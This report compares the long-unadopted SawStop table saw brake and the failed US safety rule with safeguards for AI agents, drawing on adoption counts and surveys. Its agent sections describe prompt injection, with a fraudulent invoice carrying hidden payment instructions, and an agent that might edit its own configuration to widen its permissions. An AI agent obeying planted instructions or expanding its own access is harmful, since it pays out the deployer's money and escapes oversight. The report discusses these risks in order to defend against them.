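# Why available safety features for AI agents may go unadopted without regulation

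## The table saw brake and the question it raises for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a browser, files or payments, with little supervision. A guardrail, or safeguard, is a technical feature that prevents, limits or records an agent's harmful actions. Some guardrails make the agent wait for a person to confirm an action, some restrict which files or accounts it can reach, and some log what it did. Developers know how to build these features, yet many agents lack them or make them optional. Why would a safety feature that works and is on sale be left off most products?

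American table saws raise the same question and have a much longer record. Since 2004, Americans have been able to buy a table saw with a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin, leaving the user with a small cut instead of an amputation. Most table saws still lack the brake. No federal rule requires it, although the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which can set binding safety standards for consumer products, considered one for more than twenty years.

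The saw is a useful comparison because so much of the evidence is public. Engineers have measured how well the brake works, hospitals report the injuries, and manufacturers, woodworkers and commissioners have all put their reasons in writing. But a saw mostly injures the person using it, whereas an agent with access to email or payments can harm people who never chose to use it. Agents, unlike saws, also face attackers, who plant text in web pages and emails in the hope that an agent will obey it.

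### How the brake works

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table. The user pushes the wood into the blade by hand, so their fingers move towards the teeth on every cut. Sometimes the blade catches the wood and throws it back at the user. Woodworkers call this kickback, and it can drag a hand into the blade faster than anyone can react.

SawStop, an Oregon company, sells a table saw brake that is triggered by contact with skin. The saw sends a small electrical signal through the blade and monitors it. Dry wood conducts very little electricity, so the signal stays steady during an ordinary cut. A human body conducts far better, so the signal changes when a finger touches the blade. This triggers a brake cartridge, which jams a block of aluminium into the spinning teeth. The blade stops, and its momentum swings it below the table, away from the hand.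 *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (Adler, 2017) puts the stopping time at less than five milliseconds, during which a hand moving at one metre per second travels at most five millimetres.

Aluminium and very wet wood also conduct electricity and can trigger the brake by mistake, so the saw has a bypass mode that turns detection off for such jobs. Detection comes back on when the user restarts the saw, but nothing prevents a user from choosing the bypass for an ordinary cut.

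Engineers use the term active injury mitigation (AIM) for any system that detects a body part at or near the blade and stops or retracts the blade within milliseconds. SawStop's method is one of several. Bosch used to sell a saw, the REAXX, that fired a small explosive charge to drive the blade below the table. The Felder Group makes a saw that uses an electrical field to sense a hand before it reaches the blade, then pulls the blade down with two electromagnets that repel each other. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* also mentions a saw from Altendorf, one of a group of newer designs that often rely on AI and optical recognition.

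Few manufacturers have followed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the last version of the proposed federal rule, reported that 23 firms supplied table saws to the American market. Three of them had ever offered AIM there. SawStop fitted it to every model, Bosch sold one model with it until a patent ruling blocked that saw's import, and Felder offered it on one sliding saw costing more than $25,000. By early 2024, SawStop had sold tens of thousands of saws in the country, according to NPR's *After years of trying, the U.S. government may finally mandate safer table saws*. Commission staff estimated that Americans had about 8.2 million table saws in use in 2017.

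### How well it works

Commission staff tested the brake with a stand-in for a finger. A computer-controlled arm pushed a block of conductive silicone rubber into the spinning blade, and staff wired the block to a circuit that imitates the human body's electrical behaviour. They made eleven runs on a SawStop saw and eleven on the Bosch, changing the circuit settings between runs. The SawStop blade cut between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres into the block, and the Bosch blade between 1.8 and 2.5.

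Whether that is good enough depends on how deep a cut must be to do lasting damage. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which publishes the industry's voluntary standard for saws, set the limit at 4 millimetres below the surface of the skin. Shallower cuts generally heal without complications after home care or simple treatment in an emergency department, while deeper ones need more serious medical attention. The rubber block represents flesh without its outermost layer of skin, so Commission staff subtracted half a millimetre to get a limit of 3.5 millimetres. The cuts in all 22 runs were shallower than that.

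Manufacturers questioned whether laboratory results would hold on a building site. Bosch argued that the brake might need a properly grounded outlet, which old houses and new sites often lack. Staff disconnected the ground on a SawStop saw and found no effect. Others doubted that the system would fit the small, light saws that make up most of the market. SawStop's smallest model, at 68 pounds, kept the cut below 3.5 millimetres. Staff also attached a SawStop cartridge to another maker's 33-pound battery-powered saw and triggered it remotely at full speed. The blade stopped, the saw jumped about an inch, and staff found no damage to it. The test showed only that a light saw can survive the shock of the brake. It did not include the detection system, and the design would need further development to become a product.

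Speed is the more serious limitation. The depth of the cut increases linearly with the speed of the hand, so a hand that moves fast enough will still be severely injured. The Commission thought such cases rare, based on a 2012 submission by Stephen Gass, the inventor of SawStop. It indicated that hands are unlikely to approach the blade at more than 0.368 metres per second, even in kickback. If that is right, a test at one metre per second leaves a wide margin. Gass had an obvious interest in the answer, but the Commission's own survey of injured users gave his claim some support, since the blade had not pulled the hand in in about 57 percent of cases.

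SawStop also gave the Consumer Product Safety Commission data on more than 7,000 activations of the brake in actual use, none of which ended in a severe injury. This is a strong record, but the company compiled it, and it cannot include accidents in which the brake failed to fire or the user had switched it off. Some injuries also happen when the motor is not running. In a survey from 2007 and 2008, 5.5 percent did. To account for these limits, the Commission assumed that the brake would remove 90 percent of the cost of blade injuries, and it found that a rule would still pay for itself if the brake removed only 70 percent.

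### How many people get hurt

The best count comes from a study of injuries in 2017, for which Commission staff followed up cases from hospital emergency departments. They estimated that emergency departments treated 26,501 blade injuries that year. Using a statistical model, they estimated that doctors' offices, clinics and hospital wards treated another 22,675 without an emergency visit, for a total of 49,176. About 58 percent of the injuries were lacerations, 23.5 percent were fractures, and 9.1 percent, or roughly 4,500, were amputations.

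Other totals cited in the debate differ mostly because people counted different things. The 2017 version of the proposal gave an earlier estimate of the same quantity, about 54,800. NPR's figure of about 30,000 injuries needing medical treatment matches the Commission's annual estimates for emergency departments alone, so it leaves out people treated elsewhere.

The risk to any one owner in a given year is small, at about 6 injuries per 1,000 saws in use, based on the Commission's figures. Over a ten-year working life, 1,000 bench saws, the light and cheap type that accounts for about 79 percent of sales, would cause about 56 injuries. A buyer thinking about next weekend's project could reasonably judge the brake differently from one thinking about the next decade.

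Not all the injuries result from carelessness. Adler described Josh Ward, a high-school student in Oregon who was helping a woodwork teacher and, by all accounts, following the training. The board caught, and the school's saw, which had no brake, pulled his hand into the blade. Ward lost two fingers and half the function of the others.

Emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 table saw blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no statistically significant trend in between, even though the voluntary standard has specified an improved blade guard for new saws since 2010.

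### The attempt to require it

Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, came up with the idea in 1999. The first tests used hot dogs. Gass then touched the blade with a finger and needed only a plaster. Gass and two colleagues spent several years trying to license the system to established saw makers, but by Adler's account they failed.

In June 2001 SawStop demonstrated the brake at a product safety conference, and a month later Ann Brown, chairman of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, gave the company an award. The Commission's announcement, *CPSC Chairman Awards Safety Commendation to SawStop, LLC* (2001), included a request from its staff that UL revise its safety standards for saws, now that the technology was "available and feasible". Brown said that "safety is good business" and expected manufacturers to see the commercial sense in the technology.

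They did not, and on 15 April 2003 Gass and two colleagues petitioned the Commission for a performance standard, a rule that sets the result a product must achieve and leaves the method to the maker. A company could meet it with SawStop's brake, with magnets, or with something not yet invented. In November 2004, with the petition pending and still no licensees, Gass and the others began selling their own saws.

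The Consumer Product Safety Commission voted to grant the petition on 11 July 2006, according to its *Revised Final Table Saws Market Research Report*. The vote committed the agency to work on a rule but did not create one. Soon afterwards the agency lost its quorum, the minimum number of commissioners it needs to act. In a statement attached to the Commission's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2017), Commissioner Elliot Kaye blamed the years of delay that followed on the lost quorum, "political gamesmanship" and tight budgets.

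The first formal step, an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, came in October 2011, more than eight years after the petition. In such a notice, an agency describes a hazard and asks the public whether to regulate it. This one drew about 1,600 comments.

The second step is a proposed rule, with a draft text and an estimate of costs and benefits. The commissioners approved one by 3 to 2 on 27 April 2017, with Adler, Kaye and Marietta Robinson in favour. Under the draft's single test, the saw may cut a probe standing in for a finger no deeper than 3.5 millimetres when the probe approaches the spinning blade at 1 metre per second.

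Ann Marie Buerkle, the acting chairman, and Joseph Mohorovic voted against proposing the rule. Buerkle objected that it might give SawStop a monopoly through its patents. She also objected that the Commission did not know which types of table saw, from light portable machines to cabinet saws that can weigh half a ton, caused which injuries. Two studies, begun in 2007 and 2014, had tried to find out and failed. Staff had started a third in January 2017, which later produced the injury count for that year. Buerkle wanted its results before the Commission proposed anything, but the majority preferred to publish the draft while staff were still collecting the data.

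The objection was fair, but the delay that followed was far longer than the study required. Staff finished the study in 2018, and the next vote came on 18 October 2023. The Commission voted 3 to 1 to approve a supplemental notice, which is a revised proposal with a new round of comments. The revised text kept the limit of 3.5 millimetres and made explicit that the rule covered battery-powered saws. It also required testers to raise the blade to its highest setting, where cuts are deepest, and capped how many saws without the brake a firm could make or import before the deadline. Manufacturers would have had 36 months to comply, so even a final rule in 2024 would have left ordinary saws in production until 2027.

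At a public hearing in February 2024, SawStop's parent company unexpectedly promised to give up its most important remaining patent if the rule took effect. Susan Orenga of the Power Tool Institute, the trade association of SawStop's competitors, restated its opposition, warning of higher prices, job losses and a government-made monopoly. HBSDealer's *Drama over table-saw safety* reported that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress had sponsored a bill to block the mandate. Supporters of the rule still appeared to have a majority on the Commission, and NPR reported that observers expected final approval before the end of the year.

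That approval never came, and in 2025 the majority disappeared when the president fired three Democratic commissioners. Jacobin's *The GOP Is Fine With You Getting Your Fingers Chopped Off* (2025) connected the firings directly to the fate of the saw rule. A court briefly reinstated the commissioners until the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*. On 20 August the remaining leadership announced that it would drop the proposal and several others. In the announcement, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *CPSC Withdraws Rules That Are Outdated, Fail to Advance Safety* (2025), Acting Chairman Peter Feldman objected to rules that "diminish consumer choice or hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors" (SawStop has had a German owner since 2017).

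The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, urged the same course in September. Adams reported in *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'* that the National Consumers League, an advocacy group, called this outrageous and said it was building a coalition of victims, doctors and lawmakers to press for the brake nationwide. The formal notice appeared in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, and took effect on 29 September. Under the notice, a future Commission that wants such a rule must publish a new proposal.

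The federal effort has not resumed in 2026. In January the Consumer Product Safety Commission listed the withdrawal among its successes in *Acting Chairman Feldman Highlights Key Safety Accomplishments of President Trump's CPSC* (2026), claiming to have prevented a "would-be table saw monopoly" and describing the proposal as a mandate for a single patented technology. That description is hard to reconcile with the proposal's text, which limited the depth of cut and did not require a particular device, although there was a real dispute over whether a rival could have met the limit without SawStop's patents. A later federal attempt would depend on an agency with fewer resources. Former staff fear that it is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*.

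The only sign of revival is a state bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4897* (2026). From January 2027, it would ban the sale of table saws that fail the same test, which limits the depth of cut to 3.5 millimetres at an approach speed of 1 metre per second. It covers only saws that run from a wall outlet, not battery-powered ones. It also exempts any company that cannot license a necessary patent on fair terms, which partly answers the monopoly complaint. A member introduced the bill in the House on 9 April, and the House sent it to a committee. A companion bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5281* (2026), followed in the Senate on 12 May. The Minnesota Legislature lists no further action on either.

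### Why most saws still lack it

People who took part in this dispute explain the outcome in different ways, and more than one of them may be right.

- Adler's explanation is that buyers underestimate the danger and do not bear the whole cost of an injury, so too few of them ask for the brake.
- Many of the woodworkers who wrote to the Consumer Product Safety Commission took the opposite view: buyers understand that a spinning blade is dangerous, and some of them sensibly prefer a cheaper saw.
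- For Buerkle and the Power Tool Institute the obstacle was SawStop's patents, which made it risky for anyone else to sell a similar system.
- Adler also pointed to the voluntary standard, since manufacturers had a vote on it and repeatedly voted the brake down.
- Kaye put much of the blame on the government, which had the power to settle the matter and let the years go by.

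## What safeguards exist for AI agents and how many agents have them

An AI agent can go wrong in many ways, whereas the brake on a table saw deals with one accident, a hand touching the blade. Developers have therefore built a range of safeguards for agents, each of which covers some of these failures.

Suppose a wholesaler has an AI agent manage its accounts inbox. The agent reads the invoices suppliers email, checks them against the firm's orders, and pays them from the firm's bank account. It might misread an amount and pay ten times too much, or send one customer's prices to another. A fraudster might also email an invoice with hidden instructions for any AI reading it to pay a different account. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

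### How the safeguards work

The most basic safeguard is to restrict the agent's permissions, meaning the accounts, files and tools it can use. The wholesaler could give the agent access to the accounts inbox but no other mailbox, let it pay only suppliers on an approved list, and cap each payment at $2,000. Security engineers call this least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its task requires. Ordinary software enforces the cap, so a payment of $20,000 fails whether the model misread the invoice or followed a fraudster's instructions. Wang, Li and Tian argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that such rules are more reliable than a second AI model that judges each action. Software can check exactly whether a file is inside a permitted folder, while a model can only estimate whether reading the file is relevant to the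 task.

Limits on an agent's access tend to loosen over time, however. A user who clicks "always allow" to get past one request permanently widens that access, and Wang and colleagues found no product with a systematic way to narrow it again.

The wholesaler also has to decide how the agent gets its credentials, the passwords and keys that let it into other systems. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft faced this choice with its Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud services. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, and permanent credentials did the reverse. Microsoft moved control out of the model and into the software that runs it.

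With an approval step, the wholesaler could let the agent read and sort invoices freely but require a clerk to confirm any payment to a new bank account. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on a scientific computing platform, where agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking but need confirmation to submit a computing job or write anywhere else in the user's home directory. Without the limit on writing, an agent might edit its own configuration to change its permissions. An approval step catches a mistake only if the person notices it, and someone who gets dozens of requests in an afternoon may stop reading them.

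Sandboxing means running an agent in an isolated environment so that its mistakes cannot reach other systems. OpenAI runs ChatGPT Agent on a virtual computer with limited network access, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 prominent agents (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). If the wholesaler's agent opened an infected attachment inside a sandbox, the infection would stay there. But the sandbox would not stop the agent from paying the wrong account, because the agent needs a connection to the bank to do its job. Sandboxing suits coding agents better, since a programmer can inspect the finished code before it leaves the sandbox.

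Other defences try to stop the agent from obeying planted text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them to recognise and refuse malicious instructions. It also uses classifiers that scan incoming content and flag likely injections. A more radical approach splits the work between models. One model could read the wholesaler's emails and pass on only an invoice number and an amount, while another, which never sees the emails, decides whether to pay. An attacker could still use hidden text to falsify the amount, but could not give instructions to the model that decides whether to pay.

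*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews these methods and finds weaknesses in all of them. Attackers can adapt their text until it gets past a classifier. Splitting the work makes it harder for an agent to change course halfway through a task. Fixed rules about where data may flow behave predictably, but someone has to write them in exact detail. Wang and colleagues point out that when one language model guards another, the same text may fool both.

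An activity log records what the agent read, which tools it used and what it did with them. It lets the wholesaler find a wrong payment, trace it to the email that caused it and look for others like it, though it does not block anything. For this to work, the log has to separate the agent's actions from those of the staff. If the agent uses a clerk's login, the bank's records will show that the clerk made the payment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68 percent of organisations cannot clearly tell agents' actions from people's.

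Finally, a stop control halts an agent that is already running. It cannot reverse a payment the agent has made, but it can prevent more. Staufer and colleagues found that some business platforms only let users stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager might well hesitate to do either over one suspicious invoice.

Responsibility for all this falls on three parties. The model developer trains the language model, the product maker builds the software that connects it to tools, and the deployer is the business that puts the agent to work, here the wholesaler. One company may fill two of these roles. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT Agent and the model inside it. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers. The work divides roughly like this:

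| Safeguard | Model developer | Product maker | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | Little role | Builds the settings and chooses the defaults | Chooses the accounts, spending limits and approved suppliers |
| Approval steps | Trains the model to ask when unsure | Builds the pause and decides which actions trigger it | Names the person who approves |
| Sandboxing | Little role | Supplies the isolated environment | Can run the agent on a separate machine |
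| Defences against prompt injection | Trains the model to refuse planted instructions | Scans incoming text or splits the work between models | Limits which messages reach the agent |
| Activity logs | Little role | Records the agent's actions | Gives the agent its own login and keeps the records |
| Stop control | Little role | Provides the control | Decides who may use it, and can revoke the agent's credentials |

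A deployer depends heavily on the product maker for safeguards. The wholesaler can set a spending limit only if the product allows it or the wholesaler's bank offers one.

### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues made the most detailed count of these features across different types of agent. They selected 30 of 95 candidate products that were publicly available, could do general-purpose work with substantial autonomy, and had either a large audience or a major developer. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent. Five were agents that mainly operate a browser, phone or computer. The other 13 were business platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which companies build their own agents.

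The researchers filled in 45 fields of information for each product as of 31 December 2025. They used only public material, including documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and did not test how the agents behaved.

| Feature | Agents with public documentation of it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a channel for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
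| A detailed record of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Sandboxing | 9 |
| Built-in limits on tool permissions (consumer agents) | 8 |
| Built-in defences against prompt injection (consumer agents) | 7 |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 3 |

Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails. Four agents that can run on their own (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) had no documented way to stop them. Approval steps are harder to count because products apply them to different actions. Three command-line agents prompted users for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents did so only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

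Developers disclosed even less about testing. They published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents. Only four agents had a system card, a published safety assessment, that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. Assessing the agent itself matters for the wholesaler because a model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently once it has access to a mailbox and a bank account.

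Eight of the 45 fields covered safety and evaluation. Across the 30 agents, that made 240 entries, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Business platforms had the highest share of empty fields, at 66 percent, followed by browser agents at 60 percent and chat assistants at 44 percent. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one each.

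The 135 blanks are better evidence of how little companies publish than of how little they build. Only two of the eight fields, guardrails and sandboxing, are about safeguards themselves. The others cover matters such as safety tests, capability benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents, and a blank for incidents may mean that none are known.

Even in the two fields that concern safeguards, an undocumented feature may still exist. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that a feature was missing. A company might isolate its agents without saying so publicly, or describe the feature only to paying customers. The search may also have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry but received substantive comments on only four of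 the 30 agents.

The counts can also overstate protection, because a documented safeguard may be switched off. Claude Code's entry for sandboxing describes a feature that isolates the commands the agent runs, but the user has to enable it. At least nine of the 30 products offer some form of sandboxing, but that count doesn't measure how many people use it.

ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet can both carry out tasks on websites for a user. According to the Index, ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations such as a checkout, whereas Comet continues without asking once the user has given it a task. The Index also found no documented sandboxing for Comet, although Perplexity has published research on resisting prompt injection. An approval step before a purchase is clearly feasible, since a direct competitor sold a product with one in the same year.

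The AI Agent Index website still carried the 2025 edition in June 2026, so no later count uses the same method. A broader assessment from August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), similarly described the field as generally lacking transparency and standardised safety practices.

### Built in or left to the customer

Consumer agents in the Index usually had built-in guardrails. Platforms for building agents, including Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offered guardrails as optional modules and published little about built-in protection. Seven of the 13 business platforms described ways to set up guardrails but described no sandboxing.

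Platforms have a good reason to leave the choice of safeguards to the customer. They cannot know whether a business will use its agent to summarise meetings or to pay invoices, and the same limits would not suit both. But the business cannot inspect the model's behaviour, so each side lacks some of the information it needs to judge the risk. The business may also not realise that it is now responsible for setting up safeguards.

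When a customer creates an agent in HubSpot Breeze, the agent's actions require approval unless the customer changes the setting. But agents that start automatically, when data changes or some other event occurs, can run in the background without approval. An invoice agent would normally work this way, since an arriving email starts it. At least six of the business platforms in the Index let customers deploy agents that respond to such events with no human involvement during the task.

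Some of the best evidence on how much defaults matter when users can change them comes from Claude Code, which asks the user to approve actions unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. So even among very experienced users, a majority of sessions kept at least some manual approval.

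Some users may keep approvals on because they like them, not because they are the default. The data can't separate these explanations, since there was no similar group whose copy of Claude Code started with approvals off. Turning approvals off also doesn't always end supervision. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in.

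Very few developers seem to restrict AI agents when they have to write the restrictions themselves. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 10,008 software repositories, where programmers store a project's code. Of the 6,145 files in them that configure an AI agent, 31 (0.5 percent) set out what the agent was allowed to do. By comparison, 33 percent of configuration files for the automated workflows that build and test software declared permissions.

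The 0.5 percent figure is only a rough estimate, because it comes from an automatic text search that found few matches and may miss restrictions developers set elsewhere. The agent files were also newer, with a median age of 4 months compared with 17. Still, the difference is more than sixtyfold, even though the precautions are similar and the people taking them have similar skills. A safeguard that requires each user to write a rule is likely to cover far fewer agents than one that is on by default.

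By mid-2026, approval steps were the default in several leading products. Michael and Roesner examined five of them in May and June: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and the chat and agent modes of ChatGPT. Claude and Codex asked the user by default, though they also seemed to use AI reviewers to approve some actions automatically. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or to approve actions in advance.

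ChatGPT's agent mode was the exception, because Michael and Roesner could not set any permissions for the remote browser it controls. The Index did record that ChatGPT Agent asks before a checkout, but OpenAI had apparently decided for everyone which steps needed confirmation, and users could not add their own. If the wholesaler used such a product, it would get the protection OpenAI thought appropriate for the general public, which might be too little for a firm that pays hundreds of suppliers.

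A wider count by Wang and colleagues covered 21 agent systems in April 2026. Sixteen let the user limit the agent's scope, 15 could ask for approval during a task, and 14 accepted written policies about what the agent should and should not do. None let users label data sources as trusted or untrusted, which would help protect an agent that reads email from strangers. And none automatically checked each action against the user's original request, although researchers have proposed several ways to do it.

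These shares are much higher than most of those in the Index, but they do not show that safeguards spread between December and April, because the two teams chose different products and defined the categories differently. Wang and colleagues counted a system if it had at least one mechanism of a given type. Default protections also varied widely. Codex ran in an isolated container without network access, while Aider, a coding tool, had no sandbox.

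The count of 14 systems with written policies also overstates how well they are protected. These policies are often plain-language instructions in a file that the agent reads, and nothing enforces them except the model's own compliance. Wang and colleagues compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave. An instruction never to pay an unknown account would probably work on most days for the wholesaler's agent, but a successful prompt injection would override it, while a payment limit in the banking software would still hold.

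### What businesses report about their own agents

An agent's safeguards depend on the deployer as well as on the product's features and defaults, because the deployer decides what the agent can access. The main evidence on deployers' decisions comes from surveys, and companies that sell security products paid for most of them.

Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents, sponsored the survey. TechInformed reported that 94 percent of respondents were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. But only 33 percent said new agents received just the access required for their task. Another 38 percent gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically.

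At least 61 percent of respondents were therefore confident about their agents' access without following the practice that would best justify that confidence. They may still have been right, since a periodic review may catch excess access, and some agents need a lot of it. Cequence presented the 33 percent as the share of firms that "actually enforce" the limit, but this figure is also uncertain because respondents were describing their own procedures and nobody inspected the agents.

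In the same survey, only 34 percent of organisations checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act. The rest mostly relied on periodic reviews or on permissions set in advance. In the wholesaler's case, the first approach would mean checking each payment, while permission set in advance would mean relying on an earlier decision that the agent may make payments. The survey also found that 46 percent of organisations could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done over the previous 30 days.

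Confidence depends heavily on who is asked and how. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, only 46 percent of the chief information security officers surveyed felt confident that they could control what their agents interacted with. Okta sells software for managing logins and access, so it has a commercial interest in finding low confidence, just as Cequence has an interest in finding a gap between confidence and practice.

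A much larger poll came from ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and privacy. It sells training and credentials in AI auditing, so it has a commercial interest in the topic, though a weaker one than a security vendor's. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56 percent of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. 39 percent did not know whether their organisation had a documented procedure for shutting down or overriding AI systems, and only 12 percent said that it had one and tested it regularly.

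The ISACA questions covered AI systems in general, and someone who works in privacy may not know what the security team has prepared. Even so, the poll gives some evidence of whether companies are ready to use a stop control, which a list of product features cannot. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index had a documented stop control, but the control is of little use at a company where nobody has practised using it.

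Deloitte, which also sells advice on governing agents, asked a broader question of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisation's AI work. Only 21 percent said they had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte gives examples of what such a model includes, such as clear boundaries on which decisions need human approval, real-time monitoring, and a full record of the agent's actions. The other 79 percent may still have some safeguards, since a firm could require approval for every payment and still consider its overall governance immature.

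All these percentages should be treated as rough, partly because surveys disagree widely when they ask about harm. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which the security firm Zenity commissioned, found that 47 percent of organisations reported some kind of agent incident. The figure was 65 percent in the EMA survey and 98 percent in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which the data-protection company Rubrik supported. The questions ranged from a security incident to an action outside the agent's intended scope to any disruptive event, and the Economist Enterprise survey covered only large firms already running agents. With definitions this loose, a difference of ten or twenty points between two surveys means very little.

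### How large the gap is

Commission staff could count the suppliers that offered the brake on table saws and estimate how many saws were in use. Nobody has equivalent figures for AI agents, and the number with safeguards depends on whether one counts products, businesses or actions.

Safeguards appear most common when measured by the share of agents' actions they cover. Anthropic analysed a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, by agents that customers had connected to its models. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement. Claude classified the calls and often labelled them as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds.

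The sample also leans towards the best-supervised work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and programmers have used agents longer than most other professions. Human involvement fell from 87 percent for the simplest tasks to 67 percent for the most complex. The standard of "at least one safeguard" is also easy to meet. The wholesaler's agent would meet it with an approval step for new suppliers, even if it had no payment limit and no protection against planted text.

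The adoption gap therefore looks fairly small for approval steps and permission settings in the best-known products, most of which now have them. It looks much larger for sandboxing and defences against prompt injection. It looks larger still for the limits that businesses are supposed to set themselves, where about a third claim to follow the basic rule of least privilege. A single percentage would be misleading, because the most important number, the share of working agents that have a given safeguard switched on, is unknown.

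Testing would be the quickest way to improve on this evidence. A researcher could install each product with its original settings, give it an inbox like the wholesaler's with an instruction planted in one of the invoices, and record which safeguards took effect. This would show whether undocumented features exist and whether documented ones are on by default, which the Index could not determine. Developers could add figures on how many users leave each safeguard on after a month or a year. To find out whether the safeguards reduce harm, someone would also have to collect incidents consistently and compare agents with and without a given safeguard.

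The figures on use will be the hardest to get, because no single company has all the data. Anthropic could measure automatic approval in Claude Code because it runs the product and can follow a session from start to finish. When other businesses build agents on its models, Anthropic sees only separate requests that it cannot reliably link, and it cannot tell whether an employee checks the result before any money is sent. Only the deployer knows that, and in the EMA survey nearly half of deployers could not easily reconstruct what one of their agents had done in the past month.

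## The case that markets leave out safety features worth their cost

Adler thought most table saws lack the brake because buyers underestimate the danger and do not pay the whole cost of an injury. Economists argue more generally that companies leave off safety features that would save people more than they cost, because the companies would lose money by adding them. The main supporters of this argument in the saw dispute were Stephen Gass, the majority on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the National Consumers League. The League writes in a fact sheet that "safety should not be a luxury," in response to people who would let consumers decide whether to pay extra for protection.

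A proper argument supports that slogan, and the saw is one of the few products for which someone has estimated most of the numbers involved.

### When a company adds a safety feature

A company will normally add a safety feature if it makes money by doing so. The feature brings in whatever extra buyers will pay for it, and it saves the company some of the compensation it would otherwise owe to injured people. Let w be the extra price, l the saving on liability and c the cost of the feature, all per unit sold. The company adds the feature when

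w + l > c

Society gains under a different condition. If h is the harm that the feature prevents, adding it is worthwhile when

h > c

Companies leave out a worthwhile feature whenever w + l < c < h. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 (c) and prevents $300 of harm on average (h). Buyers will pay $60 extra for it (w), and the company expects to save $20 in claims (l). The company would lose $20 on every unit, so it leaves the safeguard off, even though the safeguard would prevent $200 more harm on average than it costs.

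The gap closes if buyers would suffer the harm themselves, understand how likely it is, and can see which products prevent it, because w is then close to h. It also closes if courts make the company pay for the harm, because l is then close to h. Saw manufacturers feared that l might be negative, because selling one model with a brake could help people injured by other models to sue.

### What the brake costs and what it saves

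The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated h and c in its 2023 proposal. Staff started with a model that adds up the medical bills, lost work, and pain and suffering from injuries. They estimated that the 49,176 blade injuries in 2017 cost $3.97 billion in 2021 dollars, or about $80,650 per injury. Injuries treated only in a doctor's office or clinic cost about $24,700 on average, while those that led to hospital admission from the emergency department cost about $524,000. Amputations made up 9 percent of the injuries but 55 percent of the cost.

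Bench saws accounted for about $2.2 billion of the yearly total. Americans had about 5.35 million in use, so the average bench saw caused $411 of harm a year. Staff expected a bench saw to last ten years and discounted future harm at 3 percent a year, because people generally care less about losses that are further in the future. That gives $3,503 of harm over the life of one saw. If the brake removes 90 percent of it, h is $3,153.

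The cost of the brake is less certain. Staff used a range of $193 to $651 per bench saw for manufacturing. The low figure is SawStop's prediction that retail prices would rise by no more than $150, adjusted for inflation, and the high figure is the midpoint of a range from the Power Tool Institute. Owners would also have to replace the cartridge and blade when the brake fired, perhaps once in nine years, which added $118 over the saw's life. Staff also counted the loss to people who would have bought a saw at the old price but not at the new one. Together, these costs put c between $338 and $1,210.

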